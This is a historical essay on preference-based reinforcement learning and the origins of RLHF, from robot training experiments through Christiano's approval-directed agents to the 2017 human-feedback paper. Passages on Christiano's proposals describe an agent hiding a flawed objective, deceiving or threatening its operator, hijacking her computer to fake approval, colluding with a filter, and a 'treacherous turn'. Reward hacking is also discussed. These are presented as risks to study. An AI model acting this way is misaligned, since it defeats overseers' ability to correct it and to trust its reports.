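APRIL treated every answer as correct. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag found that this assumption failed with a real robot. They trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. After each attempt, the expert triggered the front sensors to mark it as better than the best so far, the back sensors for worse, or the side sensors if the two were equally good. The robot reached its target after five judgements in all five runs. In one run, however, the expert had preferred an attempt that spent much less time at the target. The program then gave the highest value to having nothing in sight, but recovered after one more judgement.

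Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag state in *Interactive Robot Education* that the experts in this experiment were the researchers themselves. Real people had now trained a real robot from comparisons, but they knew exactly how it learned.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, built such mistakes into the method. Let z be the gap between two attempts by the expert's own standards, positive if the first is better. Her reliability depends on a threshold δ. If the gap is larger than δ in either direction, she always picks the better attempt. Otherwise,

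P(expert prefers the first) = (δ + z) / 2δ

With δ = 0.5, a gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.25 gives 0.75, and a gap of 0.5 gives 1.

The program doesn't know δ, which may change if the expert changes her mind or somebody else takes over. It therefore assumes that δ could lie anywhere between 0 and a limit M, independently for each comparison. Averaging over these possibilities gives, for gaps up to M,

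P(expert prefers the first) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

For a gap of 0.25, this is 0.80 if M is 1 and 0.92 if M is 0.5. With a larger M, the program treats the expert's preferences as less reliable.

At the start, the program considers all sets of weights equally plausible. After each answer, it multiplies the plausibility of each set by the probability that the set gave to that answer. Weights that predicted the opposite answer with a gap of 0.25 keep a fifth of their plausibility if M is 1 and none if M is 0.25. A weakness of the model is its assumption that nobody errs when the gap is M or larger. One careless slip on an easy comparison can therefore permanently rule out the expert's true preferences. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this because it gives even very unlikely answers a probability above zero.

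The program still chooses demonstrations by their expected utility of selection, which it calculates as if the next answer will be accurate. Akrour and colleagues prove that allowing for errors would change this value by at most about a twentieth of M.

### What the 2014 experiments found

| Task | Comparisons needed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner of a 25-square grid | about 30 | simulated, with errors |
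| Balance a pole on a moving cart | 2 | simulated, with errors |
| Keep a bicycle upright | 15 | simulated, with errors |
| Nao humanoid robot, 13 states | 10 | not reported |
| Nao humanoid robot, 20 states | 24 | not reported |

The 58 cm tall Nao robot had to reach a target position such as a raised hand. The researchers wrote on their conference poster for *Programming by Feedback* that "all experts (and us) made mistakes", which suggests that they did at least some of the judging themselves.

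A Bayesian method by Aaron Wilson and colleagues had needed about 15 comparisons for the pole and 20 for the bicycle. Akrour and colleagues' program needed only two for the pole, but it started with a model of how the cart moves, estimated from 33,000 recorded steps. It also described each attempt by only nine features, one of which measured how close the pole stayed to its balance point. Once the program had learned that this feature was good, it had little left to learn about the task.

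A less expected result from the grid was that the same simulated user made more mistakes when the program assumed the user was unreliable. Under that assumption the program learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor attempts that are hard to tell apart, and the user misjudges more of them. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a good start is very important, because poor early demonstrations lead to a poor model, which leads to uninformative questions.

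### Values, and worn-out motors

By this stage, the learned weights could serve as an ordinary reward. Akrour and colleagues note that when each feature stands for one state, its weight can be read as the reward for being in that state, and that a standard RL algorithm can then find the policy. They did this with the e-puck and, in the 2014 paper, on the grid. This is a small-scale version of RLHF, so their reasons for doing it are relevant to where RLHF came from.

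Some of their vocabulary would fit in a paper on alignment, but the aims described in the sources below were not about AI safety. In 2011 they called the learned score an embedded "system of values", and Sebag (2013) used "values" in the title of a talk, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*. They proposed using this system of values to let a robot adjust its policy as its motors wore out. *Programming by Feedback* presents the method as a new way of programming and orders the alternatives from most to least expertise required: giving a reward for every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. *Riad Akrour*, a profile by the Intelligent Autonomous Systems group, which he joined in 2015, likewise describes the aim of his thesis as letting "uninitiated users" teach robots new tasks.

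### What kept the methods small

The expert had to watch whole attempts, which lasted 2,000 time steps in the maze, and give a single answer about everything she had seen. Akrour and colleagues conceded in their 2014 paper that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. Wilson and colleagues showed short clips instead, but their method required knowing beforehand which starting points would be interesting. Akrour and colleagues hoped to identify which part of an attempt had determined the expert's answer, and imagined a robot asking her whether she disliked its dancing or its running.

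The descriptions of behaviour were also crude. Fractions of time leave out the order of events, so a robot that reaches its target and then wanders off can get the same score as one that wanders before arriving. Akrour and colleagues attributed the slow learning in the grid task to a description that ignored which squares were next to each other. Finer clusters would capture more detail, but their number grows exponentially with precision. For the e-puck, the researchers defined the 16 states and five actions by hand.

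The policies were also small. The largest neural network in the 2011 and 2012 experiments had 397 weights, and the e-puck's policy listed one action for each of its 16 states. Choosing the next demonstration by its expected usefulness requires searching for a new policy after every answer, which was practical with policies this small. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, still counts this step among the main difficulties with deep neural networks, which can take hours or days to train.

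## Formal frameworks and Bayesian methods, 2011 to 2016

*Preference-based policy iteration* (2011), by Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park, appeared in the same conference proceedings as Akrour's first paper. The four worked at two German universities, TU Darmstadt and Marburg. They started from preference learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs learn to predict rankings, and wanted to bring its methods to RL.

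The longer 2012 version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, uses chess to show why this would be useful. Commentators on published games mark moves with symbols ranging from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show which side is better and by roughly how much. Chess programs trained by RL had learned from playing against themselves and ignored these annotations. The symbols rank moves and positions but don't give a winning percentage, so a standard RL algorithm has no number to learn from.

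### Comparing policies without scores

Akrour and his co-authors turned rankings into a score, which puts every trajectory on one scale. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted a theory that also covers trajectories nobody can rank against each other. The same policy usually leads to different trajectories on different attempts, by chance. With a coded reward, one can compare two policies by their average returns, but it is harder to say when one policy is better than another if there are no numbers to average.

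Fürnkranz and colleagues used stochastic dominance instead. One policy dominates another if, for every possible trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce that trajectory or a better one. They illustrate this with four unnamed outcomes, which could stand for the results of a cancer treatment. Death would be the worst and a small tumour with mild side effects the best, and the two in between can't be ranked against each other.

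| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | This or better, policy 1 | This or better, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Small tumour, severe side effects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Large tumour, mild side effects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Small tumour, mild side effects | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Policy 1 dominates policy 2 because its figure in the fourth column is never lower than policy 2's in the fifth. In many pairs, neither policy dominates the other, so there may be several optimal policies with no way to choose between them.

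### Rollouts, classifiers and votes

The algorithm modifies approximate policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr had published in 2003. It needs a simulator that can start from any state, and repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a sample of states.
2. In each state, it tries each action and then follows its current policy to the end. It does this several times per action. Each run is called a rollout.
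3. It compares the rollouts for every pair of actions. If one action did significantly better, the program records a preference for it in that state.
4. For each pair of actions, it trains a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better.
5. The classifiers vote, and the action with the most votes becomes the new policy's choice.

A problem with k actions needs k(k − 1)/2 classifiers, so a cart that can push left, push right or coast needs three. Suppose in some state the classifiers give left 0.8 against coasting, left 0.6 against right, and right 0.7 against coasting. The other action in each pair gets the remainder. Left then has 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 votes, right has 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and coasting has 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the cart pushes left.

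Lagoudakis and Parr's version learns from a state only if one action beats all the others. If two actions tie for best, it discards the rollouts, even if both are clearly better than a third. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured this waste in their first case study, which used Mountain Car and a pole on a moving cart and let the agent choose from 3 to 17 strengths of push. With three actions on the pole task, the original method could use 59% of the sampled states and the preference method 74%. With nine actions, the figures were 27% and 78%. As the number of actions grew, the share of runs that ended in a good policy fell for the original method and stayed about the same for the preference method.

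A coded reward decided every comparison in this study, because the original method can't run without one. The results therefore show that comparisons make better use of simulated data, but not whether a person could supply them. The number needed would be a problem. Wirth and Fürnkranz's preliminary survey from 2013, also titled *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the method needs a great many preferences because each one updates only one pair of actions in one state. Unlike RLHF, the method has no reward model, because the classifiers rank the actions directly.

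### What number is a death worth?

The second case study used a model of chemotherapy that Zhao and colleagues published in 2009. As in APRIL's cancer test, the program sets a monthly dose that shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, the harm from the drug. The simulated patient's risk of death grows with both tumour size and toxicity. The risk for a month is about 13% if both stay at 1 and about 63% if both are 2.

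Zhao and colleagues had trained a policy on this model with ordinary RL. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for the patient's death, and they noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Fürnkranz and colleagues call −60 "a rather arbitrary number". Any finite penalty implies that enough cures can offset a death, and Wirth (2017), in his Darmstadt dissertation *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, expresses this trade-off as the number of patients who must be cured to justify one death. If a cure earned 15 points, a penalty of 60 would require four cures per death, and a penalty of 600 would require forty. A doctor could reasonably refuse to name any such number and still easily say which of two treatments went better.

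Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two six-month treatments:

- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient dies under both, the rule gives no preference.
- If the patient survives both, one is better only if its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are both no higher than the other's.

The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients and chose among four doses. For each pair of doses in a given state, it compared ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, against four policies that always gave the same dose and one that picked doses at random. The learned policy had a lower death rate than the other five. No random mixture of the fixed doses beat the learned policy on both toxicity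 and tumour size, though at least one beat random dosing on both.

This rule treats the medical problem more faithfully than APRIL's, which added tumour size and toxicity together. However, it gives no preference when one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other is less toxic, which is when a doctor's judgement matters most. The study shows that an agent can learn without a numerical penalty for death, but because no doctor took part, it doesn't show how an agent would learn to weigh harm against benefit as a doctor does.

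### A probability for every policy

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University made the comparisons easier for a person. Their expert sees two short clips that begin in the same state, so neither can look better merely because it had an easier start. A clip lasted ten time steps in most of their tasks, but 300 very short steps, or a few seconds of riding, for a simulated bicycle.

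Wilson and colleagues assume that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. They measure how far apart two clips are by going through them step by step:

distance = sum over time steps of (‖difference between states‖ + ‖difference between actions‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector. For a candidate policy θ, let d(clip, θ) be the average distance between the clip and what θ would do from the same starting state. The likelihood of the expert's answer is then

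P(expert prefers the first clip, if θ is the target) = Φ((d(second, θ) − d(first, θ)) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's answers. With σ = 1, as in their experiments, a gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.84 and a gap of 2 gives 0.98. As in the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more likely when the clips are harder to tell apart, and the probability of an error never reaches zero.

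The program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over policies that favours small parameter values. After each answer, it updates this distribution by the same multiplication as Akrour's 2014 program, but over policies instead of sets of weights. For example, suppose there are only two candidates, equally probable at first. The first clip is at distance 2 from what candidate A would do, and the second is at distance 3. For candidate B, the distances are reversed. If the expert prefers the first clip, A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.84. A second such answer raises it to 0.97. Real policies have many continuous parameters, so the program can't list every policy. Instead, it draws a sample in which probable policies appear more often. It has to run each policy in a simulator to calculate the distances.

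The method depends heavily on people judging clips the way the distance function does. The function compares clips moment by moment, so a rider who makes the right movement slightly late counts as wrong throughout. It adds up raw differences, so an error of one unit in an angle matters as much as an error of one unit in a speed. It also cannot rate a clip as better than the target, so an expert who saw the bicycle ridden more smoothly than she had imagined would have to mark it down. Wilson and colleagues say that a more sophisticated distance could easily replace this one, but any distance to a target policy would still treat the target as the best possible behavior.

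Wilson and colleagues' tests could not reveal such problems, because no people took part. They designed a near-optimal target policy by hand for each of four standard control tasks. An automated expert compared the clips with that policy, using the distance function and noise that the learner assumed, so the learner had a correct model of its expert from the start. The small numbers of comparisons it needed are best read as what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

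### Which behaviour to ask about

Comparing clips from two randomly chosen policies often gives the program little information, so Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of choosing better pairs. In query by disagreement, the program draws two policies from its current distribution, runs both from the same state, and shows the clips to the expert only if they differ enough. This also spares the expert from judging nearly identical clips. The second method, which takes much more computation, generates a set of possible questions, estimates how much the answer to each would change the distribution, and asks the one with the largest expected change. Wilson and colleagues report that choosing questions actively can be substantially more efficient than choosing them at random.

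In 2014 Daniel and colleagues worked on the same problem for ratings, choosing which of a robot's rollouts a person should rate. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the person gives each of these rollouts a number. Ratings can always be converted into comparisons by checking which number is higher, but comparisons can't be converted back. Kupcsik and colleagues built a method in 2015 that accepts both, and their experiments suggest that a mixture works better. Wirth and colleagues want more experiments with human subjects before drawing conclusions about how to combine the two.

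### Learning a reward without a simulator

Both the Darmstadt policy iteration and the Oregon method need a simulator, and Akrour's 2014 program needed a model of how the cart moves. Accurate models for real robots are often unavailable and hard to learn. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) removed this requirement in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their program repeatedly fits a reward to the comparisons so far, improves the policy on that reward, records new attempts, and requests another comparison.

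The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features. To score an attempt, the program adds up the rewards along it, discounting later steps. Let d be the score of the preferred attempt minus the score of the other. The simpler of two fitting methods keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the sum of

d if d is positive, and 2d if it is negative

over all comparisons. Suppose the preferred attempt is 0.5 higher than the other on the feature "open floor" and 0.5 lower on "near a wall". The program will choose weights of 1 and −1, which give d = 1. If the expert later gives the opposite answer about an identical pair, those weights earn 1 for one answer and lose 2 for the other, a total of −1. Equal weights for both features give 0, which is better, so the contradictory answers cancel out.

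The second fitting method is Bayesian. With n comparisons so far, the likelihood of each answer is

(n − 1)/n × (1 if d is positive, otherwise 0) + 1/n × 1/(1 + e^(−md))

where m is a constant. The fraction at the end has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Because it counts for only 1/n of the total, agreeing with one more comparison is always worth more than widening the gap on the others. With ten comparisons and m = 1, an answer that the weights predict by a gap of 1 has a likelihood of 0.97, and one they get wrong by the same gap has 0.03.

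To improve the policy, the program uses every step recorded so far to estimate the long-run reward of each action, then makes the better actions more probable. A limit on how much the policy can change per round keeps some randomness in the agent's behaviour, so new attempts differ enough from old ones to be worth comparing. The agent made ten attempts per round, but each round required only one comparison, except the first, which required two.

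| Task | Time steps per attempt | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal on a 25-square grid | not reported | about 25 |
| Keep a bicycle upright | 50 | about 25 |
| Swing a pendulum up | 60 | about 40 |
| Acrobot, a two-link robot that must swing itself up | 500 | about 15 |

On the grid, the program did better than Akrour's 2014 method. On the acrobot, it reached a median score of −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. The simpler fitting method usually did about as well as the Bayesian one and took less than a tenth of a second, compared with 80 to 150 seconds. The simpler method fell behind only on the pendulum, where it learned fastest at first but then stopped improving.

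The reported comparison counts make the method look somewhat more efficient than it is. The preferences were computed from a hidden reward, so they contained no errors. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann also tuned several settings by hand on the same tasks, and the totals exclude the comparisons used for tuning. On the acrobot, where a random policy rarely reaches the goal, they ensured that every run got a usable preference within the first three rounds.

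Even so, the study reduced one obstacle that had kept earlier methods small, the need to search for the most useful attempt to show after every answer. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann concluded that random exploration is enough if one can control how quickly the policy changes. Their program had the main parts of RLHF and needed no model of the environment, but the reward was still a weighted sum of features that the program didn't learn, and each comparison still covered a whole attempt.

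### The workshop in Prague

In September 2013 many of these researchers met in Prague for *Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Feedback: Beyond Numeric Rewards*, a one-day workshop at the European machine learning conference ECML/PKDD. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz opened the workshop, and Sebag gave the invited talk, *AI, ML, RL, Rewards, Energy, Values*. Akrour presented his work with the e-puck robot, and Wirth and Fürnkranz presented their survey. Other talks covered unreliable tutors, recommender systems, and inverse reinforcement learning applied to the medical records of people with diabetes. All twelve members of the programme committee came from universities and public research institutes.

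The organisers mainly wanted to unify research that groups were pursuing "in a rather disconnected manner". They hoped for a common theory, comparable to Markov decision processes in ordinary RL, and for shared test problems. They also described a disagreement over whether to treat a person's comparisons as evidence of a hidden numeric reward, as many researchers did. The organisers found this assumption restrictive, but giving it up means losing properties that standard RL algorithms depend on.

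RLHF researchers later took the numeric side of this disagreement, and the 2013 survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz already contains the practical argument for doing so. They wrote that once a program has learned a utility function from comparisons, classic RL can be used to find the best policy for it. The new problem is learning the function. Researchers could work on the two parts separately and replace the RL algorithm whenever a stronger one became available.

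The Darmstadt group also used real human judgements, from the annotated chess games that had served as an example in 2012. In his dissertation, Wirth used them to train a chess program's evaluation of positions, and concluded that noise is the biggest problem with human preferences. However, the annotators had written their comments for readers rather than to train an agent.

None of these researchers gave risks from advanced AI as a reason for the work. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz's survey, and Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) don't mention such risks, and neither do the workshop's aims or list of topics. Wilson and colleagues started from how hard it is to program or demonstrate what a complex robot should do. The Darmstadt group wrote on the page for its project, *Reinforcement Learning with Qualitative Feedback*, that insisting on numerical rewards makes it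 harder to use other sources of feedback, such as advice. The German Research Foundation, which funds academic research in general, supported much of the group's work.

Wirth's dissertation, submitted in April 2017, cites the safety literature. Like the survey published that December, it takes the idea of reward hacking from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and treats it as one of four practical problems with numerical rewards.

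## How AI safety researchers came to human feedback, 2014 to 2017

In 2014, Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, began writing about agents that act on human approval. People who worried about advanced AI mostly assumed that a very capable machine would pursue goals, and they asked how to give it goals acceptable to humans. Christiano wondered whether a machine could be useful without pursuing goals in this way. He was interested in this question rather than in making robots easier to train, but his answer looked a good deal like TAMER. It led him to a problem the university groups were also working on, which was how to reduce the amount of human judgement that training required.

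### Acting on approval instead of goals

In Christiano's example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano restated the idea about a year later in *Abstract approval-direction*, where the agent picks the action a that maximises V(a), the extent to which the human operator would, on reflection, consider that action good. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to lead to outcomes that score highly on a utility function U.

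Christiano thought the difference would matter most when the designer makes a mistake. If U is slightly wrong, a capable agent has a reason to hide the problem, because people who noticed it would change U. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, which Hugh can see and fix. The drawback is that an action has to look good to both of them, so Arthur won't carry out a brilliant plan that Hugh would rate badly.

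Hugh's ratings also have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead rate the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, Arthur takes the detour.

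TAMER's agent also considers only the approval for its next action, because Knox and Stone trusted the trainer to think ahead. Christiano chose this feature because such an agent makes no effort to manipulate the person's later judgements. The 2017 paper's agent instead maximises the sum of predicted rewards over many steps, which makes it more like Akrour's robots than like Arthur.

### Reviewing a sample of actions

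In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described a version that he said one could program with existing tools, which he considered unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improves. It uses two learning programs, A and B:

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system simply carries it out.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system carries out the action.
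3. If B does, a human operator judges the proposal. She can call on further agents of the same kind to help her find faults in it.
4. A gains a point for a good proposal and loses one for a bad proposal. B gains or loses a point depending on whether the challenge was appropriate. A then proposes a new action.

Out of 10,000 proposals, B would examine about 100. If it challenged a tenth of those, the operator would have to judge only ten.

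Step 3 includes assistants because the operator may not understand what a very capable system is proposing. Christiano hoped that their help would let her evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. This is an early form of what he later called iterated amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise slightly stronger ones. It works only if A can explain its actions nearly as well as it can choose them and cannot learn to win points by undermining the review.

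Christiano was unsure about the second condition. If A tried to deceive the operator, B or another agent might expose the deception. But A might also threaten the operator, or take over her computer and make it register her approval before she had consulted anyone. An earlier version of the proposal ran the output of A and B through a slightly less intelligent filter before the operator saw it. He removed the filter because A and B might learn to communicate with it, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

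The trainers in the university groups' studies reacted late, got bored or picked the wrong attempt, and the researchers modeled those errors. Christiano, by contrast, had to consider errors that the agent itself would cause deliberately once it was clever enough. This safety concern affected the design, since an engineer who only wanted to save the operator's time would have had little reason to add B.

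### The cost of asking people

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano dated his first post on the topic to 2015. That was probably *Efficient feedback*, which outlines most of the later method.

Christiano's example is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The usual way to train one was to collect questions with human-written answers and have the program imitate those answers. Christiano objected that this treats every other answer as worthless, even one that says the same thing in different words. It also teaches the program to sound human when formulaic language would be clearer, and to guess when a person would know the answer, even though admitting ignorance might be better. In a long conversation, the program will meet questions unlike any in the collection, because users respond to its particular mistakes.

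A collection of human answers can train any number of programs. If people instead score a program's own answers, the scores apply only to those answers, and people have to score new ones as the program improves.

Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and using it to train the question-answering program while both continued to learn. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers. With comparisons, people could become stricter as the program improved without anyone readjusting a scale. He also wanted to ask people about the most informative cases and to use unlabelled data.

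University researchers had already published the main parts of this plan. Knox and Stone fitted a model to human feedback in 2008, and Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag fitted one to comparisons in 2011. APRIL and the Oregon group chose informative questions in 2012. Neither *Efficient feedback* nor *Concrete approval-directed agents* mentions TAMER or PbRL. *Efficient feedback* names only one academic work, a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell on imitating human behaviour. *Efficient feedback* also relates the plan to two standard research areas, active learning (choosing which examples to label) and semi-supervised learning (combining labelled and unlabelled examples), and lists learning to give feedback among things that safety-minded researchers might do differently.

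Christiano may have known of the earlier work, since a blog post would not necessarily cite it, or he may have reached the idea independently. Either way, the university groups had the idea of a learned model seven years before him and the idea of using comparisons four years before him.

The post does differ from the academic papers in the method's intended use. Christiano wanted to make feedback cheaper because many of the ideas he favoured for controlling AI need a lot of human involvement, and they would lose out to other methods if that involvement stayed expensive. The expense was also delaying experiments on those ideas. He proposed trying the method on systems that explain their own behaviour, because he knew of no one using human feedback to train explanations.

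### Why work on a method that might fail

Christiano's case for human feedback starts from the shortage of workable plans for alignment. In the simplest plausible strategies, he wrote in 2023, people rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, possibly with help from AI, and the system is trained to produce actions they rate highly. This does not require a formal statement of human values or a mathematical definition of accepting correction or having a low impact on the world, which other researchers hoped to develop.

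He expected simple versions to have problems, and possibly not to work at all. One difficulty is that people often can't predict the consequences of an action. A person can see whether a robot has cleaned a table, but not whether a proposed economic policy will turn out well in twenty years. Another is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can act against its overseers. The harm might come too quickly for anyone to correct, even if they knew how, and it is hard to estimate during training how likely such a turn is.

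Christiano thought it very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society, including alignment research. He argued for working on human feedback either way. If the problems came late, simple feedback might work well enough until that transformation. If they came early, researchers would need something better, but many of the proposed solutions also train a system on expensive human judgements. In iterated amplification, the person judges with the help of AI assistants, and in adversarial training, someone searches for situations in which the system fails and trains it on those. Researchers couldn't test such methods properly until they had learned how to train on a limited number of judgements.

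The argument's weak point is that human feedback is a useful first step only if the later steps are possible, which Christiano had not shown. A reader who thinks no amount of assistance will let people judge a much smarter system has little reason to accept the first step either. Christiano acknowledged this in 2023, writing that if the whole approach were impractical, most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would not be real.

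Efficiency mattered to him for another reason, which he set out in *Scalable AI control*, slides from January 2017. For any working AI system, he wanted an aligned counterpart that would be nearly as efficient and would remain so as the underlying techniques improved. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. A roboticist and a safety researcher who both want fewer queries would do much the same work at this stage. Their different motives should show up later, in what they choose to train and what they try after the basic method works.

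### Did researchers think it was impractical?

According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical for "more boring reasons" than the ones that worried him. So they took little interest in the deeper difficulties. He began working on RLHF partly to change this.

Nobody can check what people told him in conversation, but academic work had already shown that such a view was wrong as a general claim. Researchers had trained Tetris agents and a real robot with little feedback.

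Those tasks were small, though. By 2016 the systems that impressed machine learning researchers were deep neural networks that learned to play video games from the images on the screen, and these needed far more experience. Christiano and colleagues call using human feedback directly as the reward for such systems "prohibitively expensive". A person who watched 1,000 hours of behaviour for eight hours a day would need 125 days for a single training run. They estimate that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold reduction would cut the 1,000 hours to one.

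The sceptics were right about unassisted human reward in deep RL, and nobody had yet shown that a learned reward model would close the gap there. They were wrong if they thought the basic strategy had never worked. Christiano's report suggests that he was not talking to the people at the 2013 Prague workshop, who would hardly have called learning from human judgements impractical. He knew of their work by June 2017, since the related-work section of the 2017 paper lists ten earlier papers on RL from human ratings or rankings, including several by Akrour, Wilson, Wirth and their co-authors.

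### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Christiano's posts had few readers outside a small community. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented similar concerns to machine learning researchers in the language of their field. Three of its six authors, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The others were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and John Schulman of OpenAI.

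The paper deals with accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design of real-world AI systems. This covers a household robot as well as a far more capable machine. It sorts five research problems by where the trouble comes from:

| Source of the trouble | Research problems |
|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Avoiding side effects, avoiding reward hacking |
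| The objective is too expensive to evaluate often | Scalable supervision |
| The system misbehaves while learning | Safe exploration, distributional shift (meeting situations unlike those in training) |

The first two rows describe a dilemma in choosing an objective for the table-cleaning robot. A count of dark specks is quick to compute but easy to cheat, while the owner's opinion is a much better objective but impractical to ask for after every movement of the arm. A reward model fitted to human judgements is meant to be both quick to compute and close to the owner's opinion, though the agent can still exploit the model's errors.

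Amodei and colleagues gave a safety rationale for research that was also useful for ordinary reasons. Citing their paper, as Wirth did, is therefore weak evidence that a researcher was motivated by safety. The paper is better evidence that safety motivated Amodei and Christiano, since they had described the heavy need for human supervision as a safety problem a year before they published a method for reducing it.

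### The teams behind the 2017 paper

Christiano finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and went on to alignment research at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded in 2015. Amodei, who had moved there from Google Brain, was Christiano's manager.

Christiano first considered using synthetic feedback, in which a program would make the judgements according to a fixed rule. Wilson's group had tested its methods this way, as had Akrour's in most of its experiments. Amodei persuaded Christiano that it would be more compelling to use real people from the start. Synthetic feedback could have shown that an agent can learn from a practical amount of feedback, but not that people could supply the judgements, which the sceptics doubted. Amodei's advice isn't clear evidence of the safety motive, because anyone who wanted to demonstrate a practical training method might have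 given it.

The collaborators at DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, were Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Tom Brown, the sixth author, listed Google Brain as his affiliation but did the work while at OpenAI. In June 2017 both organisations presented the paper as safety research. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, mention DeepMind's technical AI safety team, call the paper the first result of the collaboration with OpenAI, and refer readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for background. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes removing hand-written goals as a step towards safe AI, calls the project representative of its safety team's work, and notes that others had already explored learning from human feedback.

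Christiano's earlier posts are stronger evidence than announcements, which show how organisations want people to see their work. By 2017 an AI company had reasons to look responsible, whereas Christiano wrote his posts before there was a result to promote. The posts already connect learning from scarce human judgement with controlling advanced AI.

### The Open Philanthropy grant

In March 2017, three months before the paper came out, Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017; Good Ventures grant record). Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation that counted risks from advanced AI among its priorities. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member.

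OpenAI originally asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant for general support. OpenAI could spend this money on anything, and most of its work at the time was on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", as well as policy analysis and basic research. The grant may have improved the conditions in which Christiano and Amodei worked, but nothing in its terms refers to human feedback, so it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy commissioned or shaped the 2017 paper.

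Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this on the grant page. It also said there that it relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading organisations of the kind it wanted to work with. It didn't say which advisers gave that opinion, but two of them worked at OpenAI.

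According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that mattered for understanding a grant.

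## The 2017 experiment in detail

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train deep RL agents with only a few hours of human time. They tested their method mainly on simulated robots and Atari games that already had a coded reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it to measure how well the agent had learned the task. For a few other behaviours, such as a backflip, they had no such reward and judged the agent by watching it.

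### Three processes at once

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulated environment. The reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them. Each clip lasts one to two seconds.
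3. The program refits the reward model to the person's answers.

The processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the person compares the next pair of clips. Whenever the reward model changes, the behaviour that earns the most reward changes too.

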